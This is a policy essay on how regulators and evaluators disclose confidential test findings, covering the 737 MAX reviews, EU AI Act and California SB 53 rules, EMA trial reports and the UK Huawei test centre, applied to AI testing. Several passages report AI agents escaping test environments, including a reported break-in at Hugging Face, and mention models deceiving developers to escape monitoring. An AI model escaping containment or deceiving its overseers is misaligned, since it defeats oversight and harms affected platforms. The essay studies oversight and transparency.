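The team worked from about May to September 2019 and met in person for four weeks in all. Its members questioned FAA and Boeing staff, tried Boeing's engineering simulator and spent two weeks reviewing certification records that Boeing held. They could not see some information because of American export controls and an international rule that bars participants in another country's crash investigation from disclosing what they learn. The FAA told the team that it would not use the review to decide whether the MAX should return to service. A separate group of experts evaluated the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

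The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (October 2019) concluded that the FAA had followed its process for approving a modified version of an older aircraft, but that the process was inadequate. The process focused on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model, so the process gave no clear reason to examine how a faulty one would interact with MCAS.

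Information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through different documents and groups of staff. Boeing did not update some of the documents when it extended the software to lower speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the main hazard analysis, and received it too late to influence the design.

Because they had the records, the reviewers could also question Boeing's assumptions. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it a little over one degree before the pilot responded. Boeing thought the pilot could easily overcome that movement. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA guidance on which those times were based. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they were expecting something to go wrong.

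They also objected to the way Boeing had calculated a probability. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To show that MCAS met this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by one in a thousand, its figure for the chance that the plane would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of failing could then pass:

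10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

The reviewers thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and noted that using it this way was not standard in the industry. Someone who read only a summary stating that MCAS met the one-in-ten-million limit could not have spotted this.

The review also raised doubts about the FAA's independence. The agency had let Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf, including safety documents about MCAS that it had at first reserved for its own approval. The Boeing unit that did this had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The review team found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees and believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

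The reviewers also reported what they found acceptable, such as the new electronic controls for the spoilers (panels on the wings) and the high-speed MCAS function when nothing had failed. This makes their criticisms more credible. They supported their findings with failure rates, staff numbers and the history of particular documents, but did not publish Boeing's files. An engineer could therefore dispute much of their reasoning but would have to trust their description of the records.

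### What Congress added

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure ran a longer and broader investigation than the engineers' review. The committee had less expertise but obtained far more material, including correspondence and internal surveys.

| | Joint Authorities Technical Review | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Independent chair and 28 specialists | Staff of the Democratic majority |
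| Time taken | About five months | 18 months |
| Records | Two weeks with certification files held by Boeing | About 600,000 pages, nearly 550,000 of them from Boeing |
| People questioned | FAA and Boeing staff | Witnesses at five hearings, two dozen interviewees and whistleblowers |
| What it published | Findings and recommendations | A report, interview transcripts and other records |

The engineers had shown that nobody had good evidence for the four-second assumption, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later found that Boeing had evidence against it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". According to the committee, Boeing mentioned the test in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never told the FAA.

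The committee also obtained results from a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) adds that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. One party's staff wrote the committee's report and used much stronger language than the engineers did, but readers could check many of its claims against the documents and transcripts the committee released.

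The FAA was harder to examine than Boeing. It supplied just over 42,000 pages, less than a tenth of what Boeing provided, and its parent department repeatedly refused to say how far it had got in answering the committee's requests. Some of the difference may reflect how many records each organisation held, but because the department would not report its progress, the committee could not tell what was missing.

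### What changed, and when

The FAA addressed the engineers' recommendations over several pages of its summary of the MAX review. In September 2020 the House committee was not convinced that the agency would fully adopt them. That December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more control over the company employees who act for it. Foreign regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment. The European authority pressed for further changes because the MAX lacked a third angle-of-attack sensor, and Canada wanted pilots to be able to switch off a distracting stall warning.

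Both investigations judged the regulator without making the full test record public, but only after 346 people had died. The engineers' method did not depend on a crash, so a similar team could have read the files in 2017, when many of the faults the engineers later described were already there. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, but it set up the review only after the second crash.

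Waiting for a disaster before asking for test records would be an even worse policy for AI than for aircraft. A plane crash is impossible to hide, and investigators can usually recover the flight data. If an evaluator missed a model's hacking ability, the result might be a break-in that nobody traced to the model, so nobody would think to ask for the test records.

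## Confidentiality in European and Californian AI law, and open trial reports for medicines

Unlike Boeing with the FAA, AI developers can refuse to cooperate with AISI and CAISI, but since 2 August 2026 the European Union has been able to compel their cooperation. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Under EU AI law, officials must keep much of what they learn confidential. California requires developers to publish some findings and report dangerous incidents privately to the state. Under European medicines law, which is far more open, the regulator publishes the trial reports that drug companies submit.

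### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots and AI agents. Developers of the most advanced ones must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from the Act's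 panel of independent scientists. No model needs a certificate before it goes on sale, so the Office decides which models it tests, if any.

In July the European Commission set out how such a test would work, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers do.

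The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before choosing one, it must consider whether the expert shares owners or staff with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. These rules protect better against a company's influence than against the Commission's, because the Commission picks the experts and receives their findings.

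It is less clear how early the Office can step in. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But the July regulation lets the Commission urgently block a model's release if it sees initial evidence of a breach. The Commission could therefore order a developer not to launch a model that the Office had never been able to test.

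### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set of questions covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

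On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. In one case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, requiring them to report incidents will not fully inform the Commission.

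Punto Informatico called the earlier questions to the two companies an investigation. In November, Virkkunen said more cautiously that requests for information come first and that an investigation was possible.

In May 2026 the Office had no hands-on access to the most advanced models. OpenAI had offered it access to one, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Office also needs somewhere to run its tests. In September the Commission was still building secure test environments and would not discuss particular models, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

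### What stays confidential

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the law, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* lists an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include journalism and whistleblowing in the public interest. Article 78 also protects national security and the conduct of investigations. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires the Commission to publish test results, though Article 78 doesn't make every result secret.

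An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 is unbalanced in practice and that regulators should get access on confidential but enforceable terms. Such access would help regulators judge developers, but it would do little to help anyone check the regulators' own work.

The July regulation contains a version of such terms for companies facing a fine. Once the Commission has sent a company its preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the file without redactions. The Commission must know their names beforehand, and they may not share the contents, even with their client. They cannot see the Commission's internal documents. Like the engineers who reviewed the MAX, they can examine a sensitive file without it being published, but they work for the company, and the public has no representative with the same access.

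The regulation also makes it harder for companies to claim confidentiality. The Commission can tell a company to justify each redaction and describe the redacted information. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also release confidential information when there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company at least a week's notice. However, these rules apply only after the Commission has opened formal proceedings, and members of the public cannot invoke them.

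Most of what the public sees will come from the developers, under a voluntary Code of Practice that helps them show they comply with the Act. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office a "Model Report" on each of its most advanced models around the time of release. The report describes the risks the developer found, how it tested for them and the safeguards it added.

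The public gets a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It only has to publish the summary as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can skip it for a model about as safe as an earlier one. The developer makes these judgments first, so a missing summary may mean that the model was unremarkable or that the developer interpreted the condition narrowly.

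### Asking Brussels for the full report

The EU's general access law, Regulation 1049/2001, will apply to the full Model Report because the Commission will hold it. Anyone living in the EU can ask for a document the Commission holds, including one written by a company. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and must release any parts it has no ground to withhold.

The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public's interest. If disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, the Commission must still release the document when there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". A method for getting bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot would fall under the first rule, and an embarrassing test score under the second. In American law, Exemption 4 has no such override for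 commercial information.

A dispute about the social media platform X shows how the override can fail. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes very large platforms assess the risks of their services each year. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for X's first report. The Commission refused and later relied on a "general presumption" that releasing such a report would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation of the platform. Such presumptions spare officials from going through a document page by page, and EU courts accept them for some files, such as those on company mergers.

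Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, read the report and rejected this argument. Platforms have to publish these reports eventually, so X could not expect everything in them to stay secret. The Commission had also said that wanting to check whether X was obeying the law was a private interest. She found in her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) that it was a public interest, which the Commission should have weighed. She also doubted that disclosure would damage cooperation, because platforms must cooperate by law and can be fined if they don't.

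The Ombudsman confirmed a finding of maladministration on 7 May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request. The Commission still did not release the report. An Ombudsman can only recommend, and a requester who wants an order has to go to court. X had by then published a redacted version, but the journalist could not check whether the redactions were justified.

Her argument about cooperation applies equally to AI developers, who can also be fined for withholding information from the Commission. But the Commission would have a better case for presuming that a Model Report is confidential. The AI Act does not require developers to publish these reports. The July regulation also has its own rules on who may see a file once proceedings are open, and such rules are one of the things EU courts look for before they accept a presumption of confidentiality.

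A member of the European Parliament complained to the Ombudsman that the Code excused developers from recording energy data that the Act requires. Anjinho closed that inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). In November she asked for more transparency about how private standards bodies write the technical standards for AI (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Neither of the Ombudsman's AI cases of 2026 tested whether the public can see what the AI Office learns about a model.

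### California's closed reports and annual total

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act does not assign model testing to any state body.

When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger security, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Pozen would call these secrets shallow, because the public generally knows what kind of information is being withheld.

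Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which may include models the public doesn't know about. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law regardless of the public interest in disclosure, whereas a requester under EU law can argue that the public interest overrides confidentiality.

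The definition of an incident is narrow. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not qualify, although it is the sort of event Virkkunen was asking about.

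From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers will see roughly how many incidents there were, and perhaps what kinds, and can compare the total with press reports. If newspapers have described several serious escapes and the state counts none, either the definition of an incident is too narrow or developers are not reporting them.

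Combined figures can hide the most important change, however. Suppose that three developers report incidents over two years. The numbers here are invented.

| Developer | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 7 |
| Total published | 12 | 9 |

A and B have become much safer, while C has gone from the best record to the worst. But the published total falls by a quarter, so a reader would reasonably conclude that things are improving. C's customers get no warning, and A and B get no credit. AISI's 40-fold improvement in safeguards has the same defect. A total also can't show whether C's models became more dangerous, C released more of them, or its staff got better at noticing incidents.

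The state could partly solve this problem without naming any developer. It could publish the highest number of incidents from a single developer, which here would rise from 6 to 7 while the total fell. It could also publish how many developers reported no incidents and how many incidents led to a fix. But so few companies are large enough to be covered that a detailed breakdown might identify one of them, and officials may decide to publish very little.

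### How Europe opened its medicine files

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) decides whether to recommend a new medicine for sale across the EU. Companies apply with clinical study reports, which can run to thousands of pages each and describe how a trial worked, how the company analysed it and what happened to the patients. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the agency publishes these reports without waiting for a request, once the decision on the medicine has been made and whether or not it was favourable. It does not publish the data on individual patients.

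The company first proposes redactions and has to justify each one. Information counts as commercially confidential only if it is not already public and its release might undermine the company's legitimate economic interests. The agency then accepts or rejects each proposal, and a company that disagrees can go to court before publication. Staff and companies handle patients' privacy separately, by removing or altering details that could identify someone.

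The agency's report on the policy's first year, to October 2017, covered about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. The agency rejected about three-quarters of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, leaving such redactions on 0.01% of the pages, or roughly 130. If companies had made the final decision, the number would have been several times higher.

A publication rule still needs people to carry it out. The European Medicines Agency suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, though it later made an exception for COVID-19 medicines. It resumed in 2023, starting with medicines that contained new active substances.

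People can also request trial reports under Regulation 1049/2001, and the leading court case arose from such a request. PTC Therapeutics, an American company, sold a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys muscle. When another company asked for the report of the main trial, the agency decided to release it after redacting some details, including certain laboratory methods and dates that could have identified patients. PTC sued, arguing that the agency should have presumed the whole report confidential.

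In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice ruled for the European Medicines Agency. The Court held that an institution may apply a general presumption of confidentiality where the law allows one, but never has to. The institution can examine the document instead, and a company that objects must then show how releasing particular passages would actually harm it. PTC had made only general objections. The Court did not follow Advocate General Hogan, who had recommended presuming trial reports confidential.

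The ruling would help an AI Office that wanted to publish a test report, because the developer could not insist that the whole report was secret. It would help a requester much less if the Commission did not want to publish. The agency won because it had chosen disclosure, whereas the Commission chose to rely on the presumption of confidentiality in the X case.

### What outsiders found in the Tamiflu files

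The best-known example of what outsiders can do with trial reports is the dispute over the influenza drug Tamiflu, which began before Policy 0070 and helped bring it about. Governments stockpiled the drug in case of a pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia and kept people out of hospital. Britain spent more than £400 million on it.

In 2006 researchers at Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, accepted that Tamiflu reduced complications of flu, based on an article that combined ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that eight of the ten had never been published in full. The researchers asked for the underlying reports. The European Medicines Agency released some in 2011, and Roche handed over the full set in 2013 after a long public campaign.

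Tom Jefferson, Peter Doshi and their colleagues published their new review in April 2014. Across 20 Tamiflu trials, the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. It caused one extra case of vomiting for about every 22 adults treated.

The pneumonia result best shows why the researchers needed the full reports. Tamiflu seemed to reduce pneumonia, but many of the cases were unconfirmed reports from patients. In the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was no longer significant. A reader with only the headline result could not have known that it depended on the form.

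After the review, a Roche-funded analysis published in *The Lancet* in 2015 found that Tamiflu did reduce chest infections and hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza. Jefferson's team had counted everyone treated for flu-like symptoms, reasoning that doctors usually treat patients before they have a test result. The World Health Organization downgraded the drug on its list of essential medicines in 2017. A 2023 review of 15 trials again found no clear reduction in admissions. Scientists still disagree about whom to count and how to diagnose pneumonia, and anyone can follow that argument because the reports are available.

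### How far the comparison goes

An AI test result can depend on small choices, as the pneumonia result did. A finding that a model "cannot" help make a weapon might depend on how hard the testers tried or who graded the answers. Outsiders could check such choices if an evaluator released the parts of its record that correspond to a trial report.

| Part of a trial report | Nearest part of an AI test record | Could it help an attacker? |
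|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before the trial | Abilities tested and thresholds set in advance | Rarely |
| Statistical methods | Number of attempts, grading rules, human baseline | Rarely |
| Tables of results | Scores for a named model | Sometimes, until the developer fixes the fault |
| Accounts of individual patients | Transcripts of prompts and answers | Often, in biology or hacking |

The comparison fails in the last row. A reader of the Tamiflu reports could not use them to hurt anyone, so the EMA had to protect only patients' privacy and a little commercial information. A transcript in which a chatbot explains how to make anthrax could help a reader hurt people, and cutting out a few words may not make it safe. An evaluator that copied the EMA's redaction process would have to black out far more than 0.01% of its pages. For some biological tests, it might be able to publish little beyond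 the plan and the conclusion.

Publication also does no damage to a finished drug trial, whereas an evaluator could safely release only the test questions it had retired.

Delay is a further problem. The Tamiflu researchers took more than four years to get and analyse the reports, but the drug was still stockpiled when they finished. Few AI models stay on sale that long. Even the EMA's routine publication, which comes months after a decision, would be slow for a model whose successor may arrive within the same year.

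But outsiders need an AI test record less than they needed Roche's files. Hardly anyone can repeat a trial on thousands of patients, but a university can buy access to a released model and run its own tests within days. It cannot do this with an unreleased version, or with one whose safeguards the developer removed for the government's testers. The evaluator's record may be the only evidence about those versions, and the parts that cover them are also the most likely to help an attacker.

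## The Huawei test centre and its public oversight board

From 2015 the British government published a yearly report on security tests whose raw results could have helped an attacker disrupt a phone network. A small centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, tested products made by Huawei, the Chinese company that paid for the centre. A board led by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, supervised the work and wrote the reports. The early reports were bland, but by 2019 the board was listing basic faults in Huawei's software and warning that the company had no credible plan to fix them.

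### Huawei pays for its own inspectors

In 2003 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion upgrade. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005, and officials first raised the security risk with ministers a year later. The government initially told the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, that officials could not have blocked the deal. It later admitted that a power to block it existed and that officials had feared how using it would affect trade and diplomacy, according to the committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013).

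As Huawei won business from other phone companies, the government persuaded it to set up a testing centre, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in November 2010. Paying for the centre made commercial sense for Huawei, which wanted to convince other governments that they could trust it. By January 2013 the centre employed 22 people, all British nationals with security clearance, under a former GCHQ deputy director. They examined Huawei's hardware and software for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Progress was slow, partly because Huawei did not start handing over all the code they needed until March 2012. Use of the centre was also voluntary, and two of the five phone companies that bought from Huawei did not use it.

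The committee had assumed that Huawei funded the centre and GCHQ ran it. When it learned that the staff were Huawei employees, it concluded that the company was "effectively policing" itself. GCHQ defended the arrangement on the grounds that employees could use Huawei's internal database of defects and had more influence over its engineers than outside contractors would. Only the director answered to managers in China, and he controlled the centre's budget, pay and promotions.

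The committee replied that the alternative was GCHQ, not an outside contractor. Huawei might refuse to disclose its defects to another company for commercial reasons, but those reasons did not apply to a government agency. Better engineering would also not prevent deliberately planted flaws. The committee recommended that the staff become GCHQ employees. If that proved impossible, GCHQ should at least audit their work, and the government should help choose them.

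In July 2013 the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) promised a review and postponed the question of who should employ the centre's staff. That December, in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, decided that Huawei should continue to employ them. He reasoned that Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would make it harder to show their code to outsiders, and that taxpayers might face liabilities if GCHQ came between the company and its customers.

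Darroch therefore gave up some independence to keep access, as AISI and CAISI do when they withhold results to keep companies cooperating. In return, he accepted most of the committee's second option. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff and chair a new oversight board, and outside auditors would check the centre every year. The government published only the executive summary of his review, according to the UK Government's *Huawei cyber security review* (2013).

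### How the board worked

The board started work in 2014. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) lists its rules and members. The chair was Ciaran Martin, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks. His deputy was a Huawei executive. The other nine members were two managers from Huawei's British business, the test centre's managing director, four more officials, and security chiefs from BT and Vodafone. The board had no independent engineers or parliamentarians. It tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

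The yearly cycle had five steps.

1. The NCSC, the phone companies and the test centre agreed which products to test. The NCSC wanted the centre to test every relevant product at least once every two years.
2. The centre's engineers ran the tests and reported faults to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases Huawei got the full details of a serious fault later, so that British companies could protect themselves first.
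3. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.
4. The NCSC reviewed the technical competence of the centre's staff.
5. The board drew on both reviews in an annual report to the national security adviser, who was responsible for reassuring ministers, Parliament and the public, or declining to.

The government paid for the audit, and the auditors had the same security clearance as the centre's staff. They checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of products or reports, or by failing to cooperate. In the audit covering 2017 they found two minor weaknesses. One, which they had also found the year before, was that nobody could produce written proof that the NCSC had approved the test plan. They also noted that Huawei had taken longer than the agreed 12 weeks to supply hardware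 on four occasions. These are small points, but readers can learn more from them about what the auditors checked than from a bare statement that the centre had passed.

Ernst & Young's audit did not cover the quality of the tests or the security of the centre's computers. The board told the firm not to judge whether the overall arrangement was appropriate, which had been the committee's main concern in 2013. Huawei had a say in choosing the auditor, because the chair and deputy chair both had to agree.

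Board members could not disclose information they learned without its owner's written consent, and the full audit stayed confidential. But from 2017 onwards, each annual report stated that the board had seen no need for a confidential annex. Although the public could not see the test results, it knew that ministers were not receiving a longer and harsher version of the report, an assurance that AISI's and CAISI's readers do not have.

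### From reassurance to limited assurance

The first report, in March 2015, was positive. A government spokesman told The Register (2015) that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". The Register noted that the report did not say what the centre did or which threats it investigated. The summary of the third report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), used almost the same words as the spokesman.

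That sentence combined two claims, that the centre was doing its job and that the risks were under control. In 2018 the board addressed them separately, finding that the centre had again done the work required of it but that the board could give "only limited assurance" about the risks.

The main reason was that the centre could not be sure the code it inspected was the code the phone companies used. It inspected source code, the human-readable form that programmers write, while the phone companies ran binaries, which are converted from source code to run on a machine. To prove that the two matched, the centre had to build a binary from the source code that was equivalent to the one in British networks. It could not do this reliably, because Huawei's own build process did not produce the same result each time. AI testers have the same difficulty when a developer gives them one version of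 a model and releases another.

According to the 2018 report, the board had already described this problem in the body of its 2017 report and acknowledged that the problem limited the assurance it could give. The 2017 summary did not mention this, so anyone who read only the summary did not learn of it until 2018. In 2016 the centre had also written a report on how poorly Huawei kept track of its code and tools. Huawei rejected the findings, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* later concluded that the problems had persisted across the company's products.

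The 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, and gave examples from the software of a 4G base station. In one example, the centre found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet traffic, in four different versions. Ideally, a product would contain one up-to-date copy. A later release had only six, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

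The centre also counted commands that copy data from one part of a computer's memory to another. Unsafe versions of these commands do not check that the data will fit, which can let an attacker overwrite neighbouring memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited the unsafe versions, but on a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, they made up about 11% of the copying commands, or more than 600. In some places programmers had redefined a safe command so that it ran the unsafe one. The oversight board suspected that some programmers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

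Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted that this budget had no detailed plan. Its next two reports, *Annual Report 2020* and *Annual Report 2021*, were only slightly more favourable.

| Annual report | Product tests in the previous calendar year | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Limited assurance, because of new risks from Huawei's engineering |
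| 2019 | 39 | Limited assurance, with no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | Progress on individual faults, but no overall improvement in quality |

The board helped readers interpret such numbers. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC explained that the centre had become better at finding them and had examined some badly written components, so the increase did not mean Huawei's products were getting worse. California's yearly total of AI incidents will need the same kind of explanation.

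According to Huawei (2019), its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, responded in April 2019 that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" (secret ways into a system) in Huawei's technology. The report's actual, narrower finding was that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had identified came from interference by the Chinese state. GCHQ had told the Intelligence and Security Committee years earlier that nobody could read so much code and be sure of having found everything. Because the report was public, anyone could compare it with Huawei's account.

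### What the reports left out

Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's briefing, called the board's 2019 report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's products that any national government had made. Even so, the board withheld the information an attacker would most want. It gave the number of unsafe commands but not their locations, and did not identify the ten known flaws in OpenSSL. It described an outdated operating system in Huawei's equipment without naming it. For the several hundred other vulnerabilities and issues, it listed only general types, such as default passwords and weak encryption.

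The report still named the type of base station and the range of OpenSSL versions inside, so an attacker could have tried the published flaws in those versions one by one. The board thought this detail was necessary to justify its loss of confidence and to warn phone companies that had no seat on the board. In September 2020 the NCSC reported that, as far as it knew, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain. This is only mildly reassuring, because British intelligence had warned years before that an attack through Huawei's equipment would be very hard to detect.

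Outsiders probably could not have obtained this material. Every page of the 2019 report carries a notice that its contents are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. GCHQ is one of the security bodies that the Act protects absolutely, so the public read about Huawei's defects because the board chose to publish them. The board promised to consider Huawei's objections that material was commercially sensitive, as long as it could still report on the risks. This promise was close to a publication rule, although the board decided case by case how much technical detail to include.

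### How independent was the board?

GCHQ was involved in almost every stage. Its staff approved the test programme, led the selection of senior managers, reviewed the centre's competence and chaired the board. GCHQ would therefore share the blame if the centre was missing serious flaws, yet it also told the public how good the centre was.

The board's criticisms of Huawei are therefore easier to believe than its praise for the centre. GCHQ had no obvious reason to be lenient with the company. Huawei's own executives sat on the board, which agreed the reports unanimously, though they knew that GCHQ could overrule them. All four reports from 2018 to 2021 also called the centre's expertise world-class. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on a software research blog, asked what the centre was world-class at and repeated a rumour that it struggled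 to recruit good software engineers. The rumour is weak evidence, but readers had no good way to check the praise either. The reports showed that the centre found many faults, but nobody outside GCHQ and the centre could estimate how many it missed.

The NCSC also defended the arrangement with an argument that was hard to disprove. In 2019 it described the discovery of so many defects as a sign that the arrangement was working properly. This was a fair defence of the centre's engineers. But if they had found few defects, the NCSC could have said that Huawei's equipment was safe and that the arrangement was working then too. An outside reviewer could have asked what result would show that the arrangement had failed, but Ernst & Young, the only outside reviewer the board hired, was instructed not to ask this.

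The board did admit some problems with the centre's own arrangements, which suggests it wasn't only trying to reassure people. In 2021 it disclosed that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre tested, and that the letter allowing the centre to operate independently of Huawei's headquarters had arrived late.

### The warnings, the sanctions and 5G

In January 2020 the British government limited Huawei's role in the new 5G phone networks but did not ban it. The board's first finding of limited assurance had then been public for about 18 months, so its warnings alone had not persuaded ministers to exclude the company. The United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May, which was the important change before the British government's next decision. In July it ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

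The board stated in its 2020 report that it had no input into that year's decisions. The report also helps explain why sanctions mattered so much. After the first round, in May 2019, Huawei started replacing American components in its products. The centre expected the new hardware to take more effort to analyse, which might reduce the number of products it could test and so the number Britain could use. As part of Huawei, the centre was also under sanctions and had trouble getting some of its testing tools.

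The sanctions therefore look like the trigger, but Huawei's poor engineering made their effects worse. The NCSC could manage the existing equipment because the centre had spent years learning its defects. Huawei's methods varied so much between products that this knowledge might not apply to redesigned ones. The warnings probably made ministers less willing to accept that risk, although the public reports can't show by how much.

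The findings had smaller effects that are easier to trace. Huawei sent the centre a complete new set of source code in 2017, and by the end of 2019 the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. In 2019 the centre also found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major fault, and the NCSC made the company rewrite the code. Other repairs were slow. Huawei took 18 months to start replacing the outdated operating system in British networks, and by December 2019 only 17% of the affected circuit boards had been updated or replaced.

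### What a board for AI testers would need

Neither the evaluator nor the officials who direct it should chair a similar board for AISI or CAISI. That would rule out each institute's parent department and, for CAISI, the White House. The chair and some members would need security clearance and enough technical knowledge to question the testers. Someone other than the evaluator should review the quality of the tests.

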